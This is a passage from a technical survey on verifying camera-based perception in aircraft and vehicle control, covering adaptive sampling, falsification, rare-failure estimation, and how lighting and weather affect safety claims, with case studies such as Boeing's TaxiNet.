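- **Straddle** multiplies the standard deviation by a constant such as 1.96, subtracts the distance between the prediction and the limit, and takes the state with the highest result.
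- **Least confidence**, the rule in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), takes the state where the chances of being above and below the limit are closest to equal.
- **Expected reduction** estimates how much each possible measurement would reduce the doubt over the whole domain, then takes the most useful one.

Of the three states in the table, the first three rules would all select the one 8 m away. Expected reduction can select a less doubtful state if sampling it gives more information about neighbouring states.

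In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of choosing samples on three vehicle detectors. They edited road photographs to add three factors (fog, darkness, and rain or snow) at nine intensities each, giving 729 settings. They wanted to find the settings where a detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed vehicles and false alarms, stayed at or above 0.65. Every method used the same Gaussian process to estimate scores at the settings it had not tested.

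The table shows the results when three factors varied and some settings failed the requirement. The target was at most 5 percent wrong decisions on each side of the limit and at most 10 percent of settings undecided. Runs that did not reach the target within 128 tests count as 128 tests.

| Method | Mean tests to reach the target | Runs that reached it, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reduction | 67.5 | 190 |
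| Straddle | 88.0 | 174 |
| Evenly refined grid | 108.3 | 150 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 113.2 | 120 |
| Random | 124.0 | 58 |

Choosing settings by expected reduction needed less than a tenth of the 729 tests. But the evenly refined grid needed only about 108, so most of the saving came from the Gaussian process's interpolation and a smaller part from choosing the settings adaptively. Choosing them by maximum uncertainty did slightly worse than the grid.

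An engineer cannot see the true error rates during sampling, so Li and colleagues also tested a practical stopping rule. Sampling stopped once the limit fell within the bands of at most 10 percent of all settings three times in a row. Under this rule, expected reduction stopped after 69.3 tests on average, and 188 of the 190 runs met the accuracy targets. The other two runs each missed one failing setting, out of six in one run and 13 in the other. Even one such miss would invalidate a safety proof that relied on that setting.

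The same approach can find failure boundaries across other conditions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) applies it to a neural network that detects runways in simulated images.

### What the confidence bands assume

The chances in the taxiing table are correct only if the assumed length scale and standard deviation fit the real error. If ℓ were 8 m instead of 4 m, the state 2 m away would have the same prediction and standard deviation as the state 1 m away has now, so it would count as good without any new images.

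Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, encountered this risk when they looked for how much perception noise a controller could tolerate while balancing a simulated pendulum. Testing a 21 by 21 grid of noise levels took 4.41 million simulated runs. A method that shared results between neighbouring noise levels found most of the safe ones after 500 runs, but after 2,000 runs it had also classified two unsafe levels as safe. They caution against too large a length scale, and their final method learns a separate length scale for each point, with shorter ones where the failure rate changes quickly.

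A band of two standard deviations also describes one state at a time, whereas a proof needs a band that contains the error at every state at once. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, studied algorithms that use such bands to avoid dangerous experiments. Theory gives a valid multiplier for the standard deviation, but as far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced it with a constant, usually 2. This substitution voids the guarantee, and in their simulations the true function sometimes left the band. Computing the valid multiplier requires an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the chosen correlation formula. They know of no way to derive this limit from ordinary engineering knowledge.

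Their remedy is to choose experiments with the Gaussian process but decide what is safe using only a slope bound and a limit on measurement noise. A poor model then wastes experiments without making the safety decision wrong. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a slope bound is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Separating the two tasks is still useful for perception, because an engineer who already relies on a slope bound can add a Gaussian process without adding an assumption to the proof.

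Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) divide the work similarly in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They split a set of starting states into cells and compute which cells are safe, using a network that renders the camera images. A Gaussian process fitted to 1,000 simulated runs helps order and split the cells, but only the reachability computation can certify a cell as safe, so certification remains valid for the rendered system even if the Gaussian process is wrong.

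They also split each cell along one dimension instead of all of them. If the Gaussian process predicts that a cell contains both safe and unsafe states, they cut it across the predicted boundary. Otherwise, they try a cut along each dimension, simulate a run from the centre of each half, and choose the dimension for which the controller's actions differ most. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, this left 8.18 percent of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 21.88 percent when they halved every dimension.

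### Putting data where errors do most harm

The harm an error does depends on more than its size. An aircraft that fails to detect another aircraft in its path may have time to detect it in a later image, or it may already be too close to avoid a collision. The most important images are those taken between these two extremes, when detecting the other aircraft can determine whether they collide.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate this importance for a given controller. They start with a rough model of the errors that perception might make, then compute a risk function ρ(s, ε), the future cost of making error ε in state s. A setting called α determines how much weight the worst outcomes receive. The importance of a state is

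w(s) = (highest risk of any error in s) − (risk of no error in s)

States where failure is inevitable have a high risk but little importance, because accurate perception would not help. The method draws training images with probability proportional to w. The researchers also tried adding the risk of each error to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that the network tends to make less harmful errors.

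They first tested both ideas on a simulated pendulum that a controller balances using camera images. Each run lasted at most 500 steps. With 10,000 evenly drawn training images, the risk term raised the average time before the pendulum fell from 234 steps to 492. With only 50 images, drawing them by importance raised the average from 152 to 500, so the pendulum did not fall in any of the five trials. These are the best results from five values of α. With the other four values, importance sampling gave averages between 273 and 438 steps, still above the baseline, though the results varied widely between trials.

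The second test used a system that detects nearby aircraft by camera and tells its own aircraft to climb or descend. The researchers trained each detector on 10,000 simulated images and tested it in 1,000 encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision without action. Sampling the images by importance reduced near collisions by 33 percent, and adding the risk term raised this to 37 percent. The risk term alone helped only slightly.

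On evenly drawn test images, the baseline detected 38 percent of aircraft, and the detector trained with both methods detected 39 percent. The large drop in near collisions therefore came mainly from a change in where errors occurred, which an overall detection rate does not measure.

Importance sampling in this form improves the network but does not measure its error. Corso and colleagues state that their methods give no safety guarantee and that the resulting systems still need testing. After training, an engineer still has to measure the envelope over the whole reachable set, including states with few training images.

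Sampling can also account for the consequences of an error by using a tolerance that varies with the state. If the taxiing controller tolerated an error of 1.5 m in the nine central cells, a sampled error of up to 1.1 m would be low enough to stop sampling there, and more images could be used for cells with a tighter tolerance.

### Why a conformance rate needs random samples

The slope argument does not depend on how the engineer chose the images, so it works just as well with images chosen adaptively. But bounding a conformance rate with Hoeffding's inequality or conformal prediction requires that the choice of images not depend on earlier results.

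Suppose the module leaves its envelope in a quarter of the area of the three doubtful cells and nowhere else. That is 3 percent of the square, so the true conformance rate is 97 percent. If 12 of the 48 new images fail and the other 61 of the 73 images in total pass, the measured rate is only 84 percent. Weighting each image by the area of its cell appears to solve the problem, because the 12 failures then represent 12 m² of the 400 m², which gives the correct 97 percent.

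Area weighting can still underestimate the failure rate, because a cell keeps its single image only if the first result is good. For example, the module might fail in half of a large cell while the slope bound is too low to rule this out. If a random first image passes, the cell counts as free of failures. If the image fails, the engineer splits the cell and finds a failure rate of about 50 percent. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the estimate averages about 25 percent, half the true rate.

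A sound correction weights each image by the inverse of its probability of selection. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that this works exactly when the sampling algorithm sets that probability, because the engineer then knows how strongly it favours each area. The correction does not work for a rule that always takes the highest-scoring state, since every other state then has zero probability of selection.

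The engineer could instead draw half the new images evenly from the square and half from the three doubtful cells. Those cells then receive 56 percent of the images but fill 12 percent of the area, so each image there has a weight of 0.12/0.56 = 0.21. Images elsewhere have a weight of 2. The correction is unbiased, but an image can now count double. For a gap of 1 percentage point at 99.9 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many images as before, or 138,156. (A bound that used the measured variance could need far fewer if most failures really were in the doubtful cells.)

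Weights remove the bias from selecting images but not the bias from testing on training data, two biases that *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) reports that using weights to correct the selection bias while training deep networks can be ineffective or even harmful.

Conformal prediction also has a weighted form. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the calibration data must cover every region that the system will meet in operation, and the errors at a given input must follow the same distribution in calibration and operation. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the weighting to data collected over several adaptive rounds, but warns that the most general version may be impossible to compute.

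A separate test set, the remedy for an envelope fitted to its own samples, also works here and is simpler. The engineer trains the module and fits the envelope on adaptive images, then draws new states at random for a single final check. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that methods that use conformal prediction during training typically need a separate calibration set of this kind. In the taxiing check, 688 random images are enough to establish a 99 percent conformance rate if none fails. About 605 of these will fall in the large accepted cells, so they also test the slope bound where the adaptive images tested it least.

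### When adaptive sampling saves little

How many images this saves depends on how many cells pass in the first round. If k of the 25 taxiing cells need splitting into 16, the total is 25 + 16k images. That is 73 images if three cells need splitting and 217 if 12 do. If all 25 do, the total is 425, which is more than the full grid.

Suppose the error is 0.85 m everywhere in the square. No large cell passes, and the adaptive method takes all 425 images. A plain 14 by 14 grid would have needed only 196, because the error can rise by just 0.14 m between its images. The engineer can limit the number of extra images by switching to a grid if most cells fail the first round.

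Bachoc and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples adaptive methods need grows at the same rate as for a uniform grid. Their argument uses a function that is flat except for one small bump. Measurements elsewhere give no information about the bump, so any method has to search the whole domain for it. Adaptive sampling does better if it can quickly rule out much of the domain.

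In a simulator, a second round of sampling takes no more effort than the first, but on a real runway it means another visit, perhaps in different light. The new errors may then differ from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the state.

With more state variables, sampling only the boundary where the error crosses the tolerance can still require too many images. That boundary, if it exists, is usually a curve in a two-variable domain and a surface in a three-variable one. With six variables and 20 levels per axis, a flat boundary across the domain passes through 3.2 million of the 64 million cells. Sampling only those cells would reduce the number of images by a factor of 20, but 3.2 million is still too many to collect on a real runway. With twelve variables, the boundary would require about 200 trillion images.

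## Searching for states where perception fails

Adaptive sampling maps the perception error over a whole region, while falsification searches for a single run in which the system breaks its safety requirement. Engineers often try falsification before attempting a proof, because one such run, called a counterexample, shows that the safety claim is false for the chosen starting states and environments.

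### Scoring a run

A search works better if it can tell a run that easily meets the requirement from a near miss. Engineers therefore give each run a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For example, if the taxiing aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline, the score is 10 m minus its greatest distance from the centreline during the run. A run that strays 7.2 m scores 2.8 m, and one that strays 10.5 m scores −0.5 m.

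Falsification is the problem of minimising this score, written ρ, over the starting state x₀ and the environment e:

1. Choose x₀ and e.
2. Simulate the run. At each step, the simulator renders an image, the perception module and controller process it, and the dynamics give the next state.
3. Compute ρ(x₀, e).
4. If it is negative, report a counterexample. Otherwise, use the scores so far to choose the next x₀ and e.

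The score for a more complicated requirement combines simpler scores. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two scores. These operations put kinks in the score, and most simulators do not supply its slope, so the search has to use score values alone.

Random search draws starting states and environments independently. It needs the least information from the simulator, only whether each run succeeded or failed. If one run in 1,000 fails, finding a failure takes 1,000 runs on average, and about 3,000 runs give a 95 percent chance of finding one.

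Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process to the scores, then tries a run whose predicted score is low or very uncertain. It needs few search variables and a graded score that varies fairly smoothly. It suits slow simulators, where the simulation time saved outweighs the extra calculation.

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of runs from a probability distribution, keeps the lowest-scoring few percent, fits the distribution to those and repeats. It uses only the ranking of the runs, but it needs many runs per batch and a family of distributions that can match the failures, since a single bell curve fits two separate groups of failures badly.

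Both guided methods depend on an informative score, and so does a more recent alternative. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) asked a language model to propose each simulation after showing it the requirement and the earlier results. They tested this method on 21 requirements for systems such as an automatic transmission and a fighter jet's ground-avoidance system, none of which used a camera. It matched or beat the best tools from a 2025 competition on 14 of the requirements. On six, it found a counterexample in the first simulation every time, partly because the model could infer from input names such as "throttle" and "brake" how to exceed a speed limit.

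The language model found no counterexample for four requirements within its limit of 100 simulations. For two of these, the score depended on the selected gear and stayed at fixed levels, so it didn't show whether the search was getting closer to a counterexample. A perception module that either detects the runway or misses it can produce the same plateau.

### Finding the tolerated error first

Simulating a complete run for every candidate is slow, and many perception errors do no harm. Engineers can split the search into two stages. In the first, they replace the perception module with artificial errors and find the largest error γ(x) that the controller tolerates at each state x. In the second, they look for a state and environment where the module's real error ε(x, e) is larger, which means minimising

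γ(x) − ε(x, e)

The first stage needs no images and the second needs one per candidate, whereas a complete 30-second run at 20 images per second would need 600.

In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) compared the errors of a camera system that lands a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58 with the errors the aircraft's controller could tolerate. Their requirement limits the aircraft's speeds and its deviation from the landing path during the final 800 m. They used the search tool Breach to add noise to one state variable at a time, and raised the limit on the noise until Breach found a violation. The controller tolerated errors of 6.5 m in sideways position and 2.5 degrees in yaw. The camera system's average errors were 0.28 m and 0.04 degrees, and landings that began on the correct path met the requirement.

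The evidence for these tolerances is weak, because Breach tried only five samples for each noise limit. Testing one variable at a time also misses errors that are dangerous only in combination. The taxiing controller in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) multiplies the estimated position in metres by 0.74 and the heading in degrees by 0.44, then adds the results. A position error of 1 m therefore affects the steering as much as a heading error of 1.7 degrees. If both errors change the steering in the same direction, the effect doubles.

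Shoouri and colleagues then started landings from a 21 by 21 grid of offsets, up to 10 m sideways and 10 m vertically. With the true state, the aircraft landed acceptably from offsets of −6 to 7 m sideways and −9 to 8 m vertically. With the camera, these ranges shrank to −4 to 6 m and −7 to 6 m, reducing the area by about 41 percent. The boundary between success and failure also blurred, because the camera's errors were hard to predict. In some failed landings, the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the camera's view. Li and colleagues point out that the study did not vary the environment, so its results do not cover landings in poor light.

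Tests can also add artificial errors on top of a realistic level of noise. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test framework that distorts the perception output just before it reaches the controller. Its baseline already includes ordinary sensor error, so comparing runs with and without the added distortion isolates the harm the distortion causes.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) considers a module that only reports whether an obstacle is present, and uses two extreme cases instead of the size of the error. It simulates the vehicle once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Images matter only for starting conditions that are safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second, which the paper calls the region of uncertainty.

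They applied this to an automatic braking system that uses radar up to 30 m and a camera beyond that. To search for misclassified images, they placed a car in a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, an image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. With a dim picture of such a car 40 m ahead and a starting speed of 25 mph, the simulated vehicle crashed (score −24.60). At 28 mph and 50 m, the misclassification was harmless (score 9.93). A second classifier missed a car less than 5 m away, also harmlessly, because the radar covers that range.

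If engineers could prove that the vehicle is safe outside the region of uncertainty no matter what the classifier outputs, they would need no images there. Two simulations do not prove this, because a classifier that is right at some steps and wrong at others might do more harm than one that is always wrong. The proof would have to cover every possible sequence of outputs.

Instead of searching run by run, Chakraborty and Bansal rendered an image at every point of a 101 by 101 by 101 grid covering a taxiing aircraft's sideways position, position along the runway and heading. From the resulting steering commands, they calculated every state from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway, up to the accuracy of the grid. They repeated the calculation with perfect perception to see which failures the perception network caused. Many of these were near the runway's edges with the aircraft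 pointing outwards, where little of the runway is in the camera's view. The method can find rare failures that random runs would miss, but it needed about a million images for one environment and would need about 100 million with a fourth state variable.

### Failures in Boeing's taxiing system

The most complete example of falsification followed by repair is *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020). The team tested TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, using VerifAI, a toolkit for simulation-based testing introduced in *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019). Boeing did not tell the testers which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

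The tests varied the aircraft's sideways position, distance along the runway and heading, as well as the cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from the runway's direction. It had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended.

Random search was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2 percent of the time, and it left the runway in 9.1 percent of runs. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande and colleagues likewise report that uniform sampling found most of the failing runs in their experiments. Explaining TaxiNet's failures required plotting the score against each variable. The plots showed that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and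 veered off where another runway crosses, about 1,450 m along. It was also erratic on clear afternoons.

The testers suspected that the erratic behaviour came from the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the picture after noon and is much fainter under cloud. When they reran the clear-sky tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the behaviour disappeared. They also reran the counterexamples with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the errors came from the network and not the controller. *PASS* (2026), a landing simulator, supports similar experiments by letting engineers change lighting, weather or runway markings while the flight path and camera geometry stay fixed.

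Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network several times, each time with as many images as Boeing had used. They sampled the six variables at random for one training set and with a Halton sequence, which spreads samples more evenly, for another. A third set contained extra images from the start of the runway and the area around the intersection.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
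|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from weak areas | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from broader coverage, not from the counterexamples. The extra images helped at the intersection, but elsewhere on the runway they made the network worse than the random and Halton versions. Even the best version failed in 14 percent of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system.

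Adding failures to an existing training set helped even less. The cross-entropy method learned where the network trained on random images failed, and after about 1,200 runs it placed 95 percent of its samples between 1,200 m and 1,600 m along the runway. The researchers then added 20 percent more images to the random training set and continued training. The success rate rose from 82 to 85 percent when the added images were random. It stayed at 82 percent when they came from the learned failure distribution and fell to 73 percent when they showed only the intersection.

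Counterexamples have a use besides retraining. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) also uses taxiing failures to train a run-time monitor, which switches to a fallback controller when it predicts a failure.

### Estimating how rare a failure is

TaxiNet failed often enough for random runs to measure its failure rate, but a better system may not. Suppose an obstacle detector misses 1 percent of the time and a crash requires 20 misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of 20 in a row is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and no practical number of ordinary simulations can be expected to produce a crash.

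Importance sampling solves this by simulating failures more often than they occur. The engineer draws the detector's outputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, and weights each run by its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal misses the obstacle half the time, each miss has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Twenty misses in a row then occur with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, and have a combined weight of 0.02²⁰. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁴⁰, the true probability of twenty misses.

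A proposal distribution that misses obstacles half the time at every step works badly in practice. If a run has 100 steps and only 20 matter, the proposal also causes about 40 misses in the other 80, which reduce the run's weight by a further factor of about 10⁵⁶. Almost every simulated crash then has negligible weight, and the estimate depends on a few runs that happen to have much larger weights.

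In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) learned a state-dependent proposal distribution that causes missed detections only where they matter. They first trained a perception error model, which predicts the chance of detection from 14 numbers describing the obstacle's type, position, rotation and visibility. The training data came from running a real detector on photographs of traffic, so the simulator did not have to render realistic images.

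In their test, a car travels at 70 km/h, 15 m behind another car that brakes suddenly. The proposal sets the chance of detection based on the distance between the cars. They trained the proposal in ten rounds of 100 simulations, fitting it after each round to the runs that came closest to a crash. To stop a few runs from dominating the training, they raised the weights to the power 0.1. The final proposal detects the other car at a normal rate when it is far away and misses it more often as braking becomes more urgent.

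| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 0 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Detection half the time | 77 in 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection half the time | 748 in 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned proposal | 52 in 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The learned proposal produced fewer crashes than the simple one, but its crashes were far more likely to occur in reality. Its estimate still has a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the estimate is useful mainly for its order of magnitude.

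The estimate also depends on the error model being right. That model predicted detections only slightly better than the average detection rate did, with a 13 percent lower prediction loss, and it does not account for weather or time of day. It also assumes that misses are independent given the 14 numbers. If one car in a million had a paint colour that the detector always missed, the chance of a crash would be about 10⁻⁶, which is 200 million times the estimate.

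A proposal can also miss a whole type of failure. The correction is unbiased only if the proposal gives a positive probability to every failure that could occur, and in practice a tiny probability is almost as bad as none. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compared methods on four simulated systems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000. Each method had 50,000 runs, and the table shows its average error as a percentage of the true probability.

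| Method | Pendulum | Pedestrian crossing | Aircraft collision | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy, same proposal at every state | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| State-dependent proposal | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The pendulum could fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one direction and so estimated about half the true probability. For the F-16, the state-dependent method learned to increase the error in the observed roll angle just before the aircraft should pull up. An engineer can use this to choose where to take more images, even if the probability is uncertain.

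### Adding counterexamples to the envelope

A counterexample from a complete run contains many images, and any of them may have an estimate outside the envelope. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, use such runs to build a model that assigns each state a set of possible estimates, including any made at that state in the failing runs. They then design a controller for the model, search for new counterexamples and repeat. This takes little data because it concentrates on errors the controller cannot handle, but the sets are not guaranteed to contain all the module's estimates.

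Adding a counterexample to the envelope means widening it both at that state and around it. Suppose a search finds an error of 1.3 m in the taxiing example, where the tolerance is 1.0 m and the slope bound is 0.2 m per metre. The nearest other image is 4 m away and has an error of 0.8 m. On the line between them, the error could rise to 1.45 m at a point 0.75 m from the counterexample, so an envelope widened to 1.3 m would still be too narrow there.

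The slope bound also implies that the error must exceed 1.0 m at every state less than 1.5 m from the counterexample, because it cannot fall any faster. Without a slope bound, the error could exceed 1.0 m at a single state or across half the runway. However large the failing region is, widening the envelope beyond 1.0 m to cover it may make the safety proof fail. The engineer must then improve the module, change the controller or narrow the claim, for instance by removing the environment in which the failure occurred.

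Sometimes a counterexample refutes the slope bound. Suppose the engineer had already covered the square with a 1 m grid in the same environment and found no error above 0.9 m. Distance in this example is the larger of the differences in position and heading, so even a state at the corner of a grid cell is only 0.5 m from the image at its centre. The error therefore rises by at least 0.4 m between that image and the counterexample, which gives a slope of at least 0.8, four times the assumed bound. The proof fails over the whole square because it used the same bound for every gap between images.

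Counterexamples, like other adaptively chosen images, should not be counted when measuring the conformance rate. If 10 of 1,000 random images fall outside the envelope, adding 50 failures found by a search lowers the measured rate from 99 to 94.3 percent, although the module has not changed.

### When a search finds nothing

Ghosh and colleagues declare success when Bayesian optimisation finds no counterexample within a fixed number of attempts. This is a reasonable stopping rule, but it proves only that the simulated runs were safe. The search can miss a small failing region if the surrounding scores are good, because nothing in those scores directs it there.

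The earlier rule for random images without a failure also applies to these runs if they were drawn independently at random. For example, 4,000 safe runs give 99.9 percent confidence that fewer than 0.18 percent of runs from the same distribution fail. An engineer who also wants a guided search can draw every second run at random, regardless of earlier results, and calculate the bound from those random runs alone.

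Importance sampling gives no such bound by itself. If no simulated run fails, its estimate is zero, whether the system never fails or the proposal distribution missed the failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* reweights the points from its guided search in a similar way, and its estimate is guaranteed to equal the true probability only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

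A guided search can support a worst-case bound if its samples cover the domain and the engineer knows a slope bound. Getting such a bound is much easier for single images than for complete runs. If the distance between two runs can grow by 5 percent per step, runs that start 0.1 m apart can be 13 m apart after 100 steps, so starting states would have to be extremely close together to rule out a failure between them. In the two-stage search, each image tests the error at one state, so the ordinary grid calculation applies if the tolerances from the first stage are correct.

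## Lighting, weather and scene content

A grid of images taken at noon under a clear sky proves conformance only for that environment. Aircraft also taxi at dusk, in rain and past parked vehicles, and each of these conditions can change the perception error even when the aircraft's state is the same.

### Four ways to treat the environment

The engineer can treat lighting, weather and other nuisance variables in four ways, and each supports a different claim:

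- **Hold the conditions fixed.** The engineer takes every image in one environment, as in the 400-image taxiing grid, and the proof holds only there.
- **Bound the worst case.** The engineer describes each condition by a number, such as the sun's angle or the density of the fog, and covers its range with samples. The proof then holds for every environment within those ranges.
- **Bound a probability.** The engineer draws environments at random and counts those in which the module leaves its envelope. The claim then holds for most environments.
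- **Restrict the claim.** The engineer starts with wide ranges, removes the environments in which the module performs badly, and proves safety for the rest.

To bound the worst case, the engineer adds an axis to the grid for each condition. Two condition axes with 20 levels each raise the number of images from 400 to 160,000. Each condition also needs its own slope bound, because the bound of 0.2 m per metre assumes a fixed environment. Suppose moving one level along either condition axis changes the error by at most 0.2 m. The nearest sample may be 0.5 m away in state and half a level away on each condition axis, so the error could rise by 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 m between samples. The largest sampled error allowed then falls from 0.9 m to 0.7 m. The claim covers only conditions that have an axis, so a grid with axes for sun angle and fog does not cover a wet runway.

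An engineer can bound the probability that an environment causes a failure by checking the whole 400-image grid in each of many random environments. If 299 environments all pass, fewer than 1 percent of environments fail, with 95 percent confidence. This takes 119,600 images however many conditions vary, whereas a grid with six condition axes would take 25.6 billion. But the random environments must come from the same distribution as those in operation, and any remaining failures may all occur in the same kind of weather.

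If the safety claim is restricted to certain environments, the operators or an instrument must check, before and during each run, that the current environment is one of them. For example, a proof that excludes glare doesn't help a crew that can't tell when the camera will encounter glare.

### Every environment or most environments

The worst-case claim requires conformance in every environment in E, so the envelope must be wide enough for the worst weather in E, however rare. With this wider envelope, the proof still holds if the weather changes during a run. An engineer could fit a narrower envelope to each kind of weather, but a proof for dry weather would not cover a run in which it starts to rain.

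"Conforms in 99 percent of environments" can mean that 99 percent of environments have no failing state, or that each state fails in only 1 percent of environments. Suppose the sun has 100 equally likely positions. If one position blinds the camera at every state and the others cause no failures, 99 percent of environments have no failing state. If each position instead causes a reflection that makes a different 1 percent of states fail, each state still conforms in 99 percent of environments, but every environment has failing states, so a safety proof might not cover any run.

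In both cases, a randomly chosen state and environment conform with probability 99 percent. LearnContract, the fitting procedure of Li and colleagues, measures conformance on such random pairs, so the measured rate does not show which case applies. To find out, the engineer has to test many states in the same environment.

If 99 percent of environments are free of failures, that figure applies directly only to runs in which the environment stays the same. A run that passes through ten environments, each drawn from the same distribution, has up to a 10 percent chance of including at least one where failures occur.

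### An aircraft landing in changing light

The 2023 landing study by Li and colleagues restricts the claim. Their simulated aircraft follows a 3-degree descent path that starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point, at a height of 120 m. It must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abandon the landing. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric algorithm uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation.

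The researchers varied the ambient light intensity from 0.2 to 1.2 and the angle of a spotlight, which represents the sun, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians relative to the runway (about −6 to 34 degrees). The nominal environment has a light intensity of 1.0 and a sun angle of 0. They aimed for 90 percent conformance with a gap of 1 percentage point and 99.9 percent confidence, and rounded the required number of samples up to 40,000.

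The algorithm needed 12 refinements to bring the whole reachable set inside the boxes, removing environments where the estimates were far from the true state. The final envelope's conformance was 92.4 percent on the samples and 98.6 percent on simulated landings.

The accepted environments form an irregular region. The algorithm removed many environments with a light intensity below 0.6 or above 1.15, but it also removed a patch close to the nominal light, with intensities of 0.95 to 1.1 and sun angles of 0.25 to 0.4 radians. In that patch, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles, perception was reliable at intensities of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim ambient light.

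Testing one condition at a time would have been misleading. Varying only the sun angle in nominal light would have revealed the glare but suggested that those angles are always bad. Varying only the light with the sun angle at 0 would have suggested that dim light is always bad. Only tests that vary both together show that the two effects can cancel out.

All 30 simulated landings in the accepted environments met the requirement, including the one that left the computed reachable set. Li and colleagues also simulated 10 landings in the removed environments, and 8 failed. These results support the algorithm's choice of region, although the failure rate in the accepted environments could still be as high as 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. The two successes in the removed environments suggest that the algorithm may also remove some usable ones.

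The reachability calculation covers every estimate in the envelope, but the conformance target allows 10 percent of estimates to fall outside it, so the study does not prove that landing is safe in every accepted environment. Li and colleagues also caution that their method makes sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in operation.

A separate test with 80,000 samples measured the effect of removing environments. Three refinements left 71,215 samples and six left 62,638, so six refinements removed about a fifth of the samples along with their environments. The envelope became narrower each time, while its measured conformance rose from 85.9 percent to 87.5 percent after three refinements and 89.1 percent after six.

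The accepted region was simpler for their racing drone. They varied fog from none to heavy and light from bright to dark, and the algorithm accepted a roughly ball-shaped region around clear, bright conditions. The drone broke its requirement in 19 of 20 simulated flights outside that region.

### Landing with real airport scenery

In the 2025 version by Li and colleagues, the aircraft must also converge to its landing path. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be. If V falls at or above a minimum rate whenever the aircraft is outside a target region, the aircraft must eventually reach that region. V is half the squared position error plus a term for the orientation error. The target region contains the states where V is at most 6.48, which limits the position error to 3.6 m, since 3.6²/2 = 6.48.

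The algorithm divides the states into small cells. In each cell outside the target, it calculates an upper limit on the rate of change of V, allowing for every estimate in the envelope. If V might not decrease in one of these cells, the algorithm removes environments and fits a new envelope.

Li and colleagues applied this method to images from the Gazebo simulator, over the same ranges of light and sun angle, and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. For the airport images, they varied light intensity from 0.6 to 1 and snow level from 0 to 0.4. They found stable operating conditions with both kinds of image, and the accepted regions were again irregular.

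The Google Earth images show the buildings, markings and surroundings of real airports, so they test perception on more realistic scenery than the earlier study did. The weather is still simplified. A single number for snow cannot distinguish a thin layer over the runway markings from snow ploughed into banks along the edges, although the two may affect the key points very differently. The ranges also leave out the dimmest light used in the Gazebo tests.

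### Fifty days of weather

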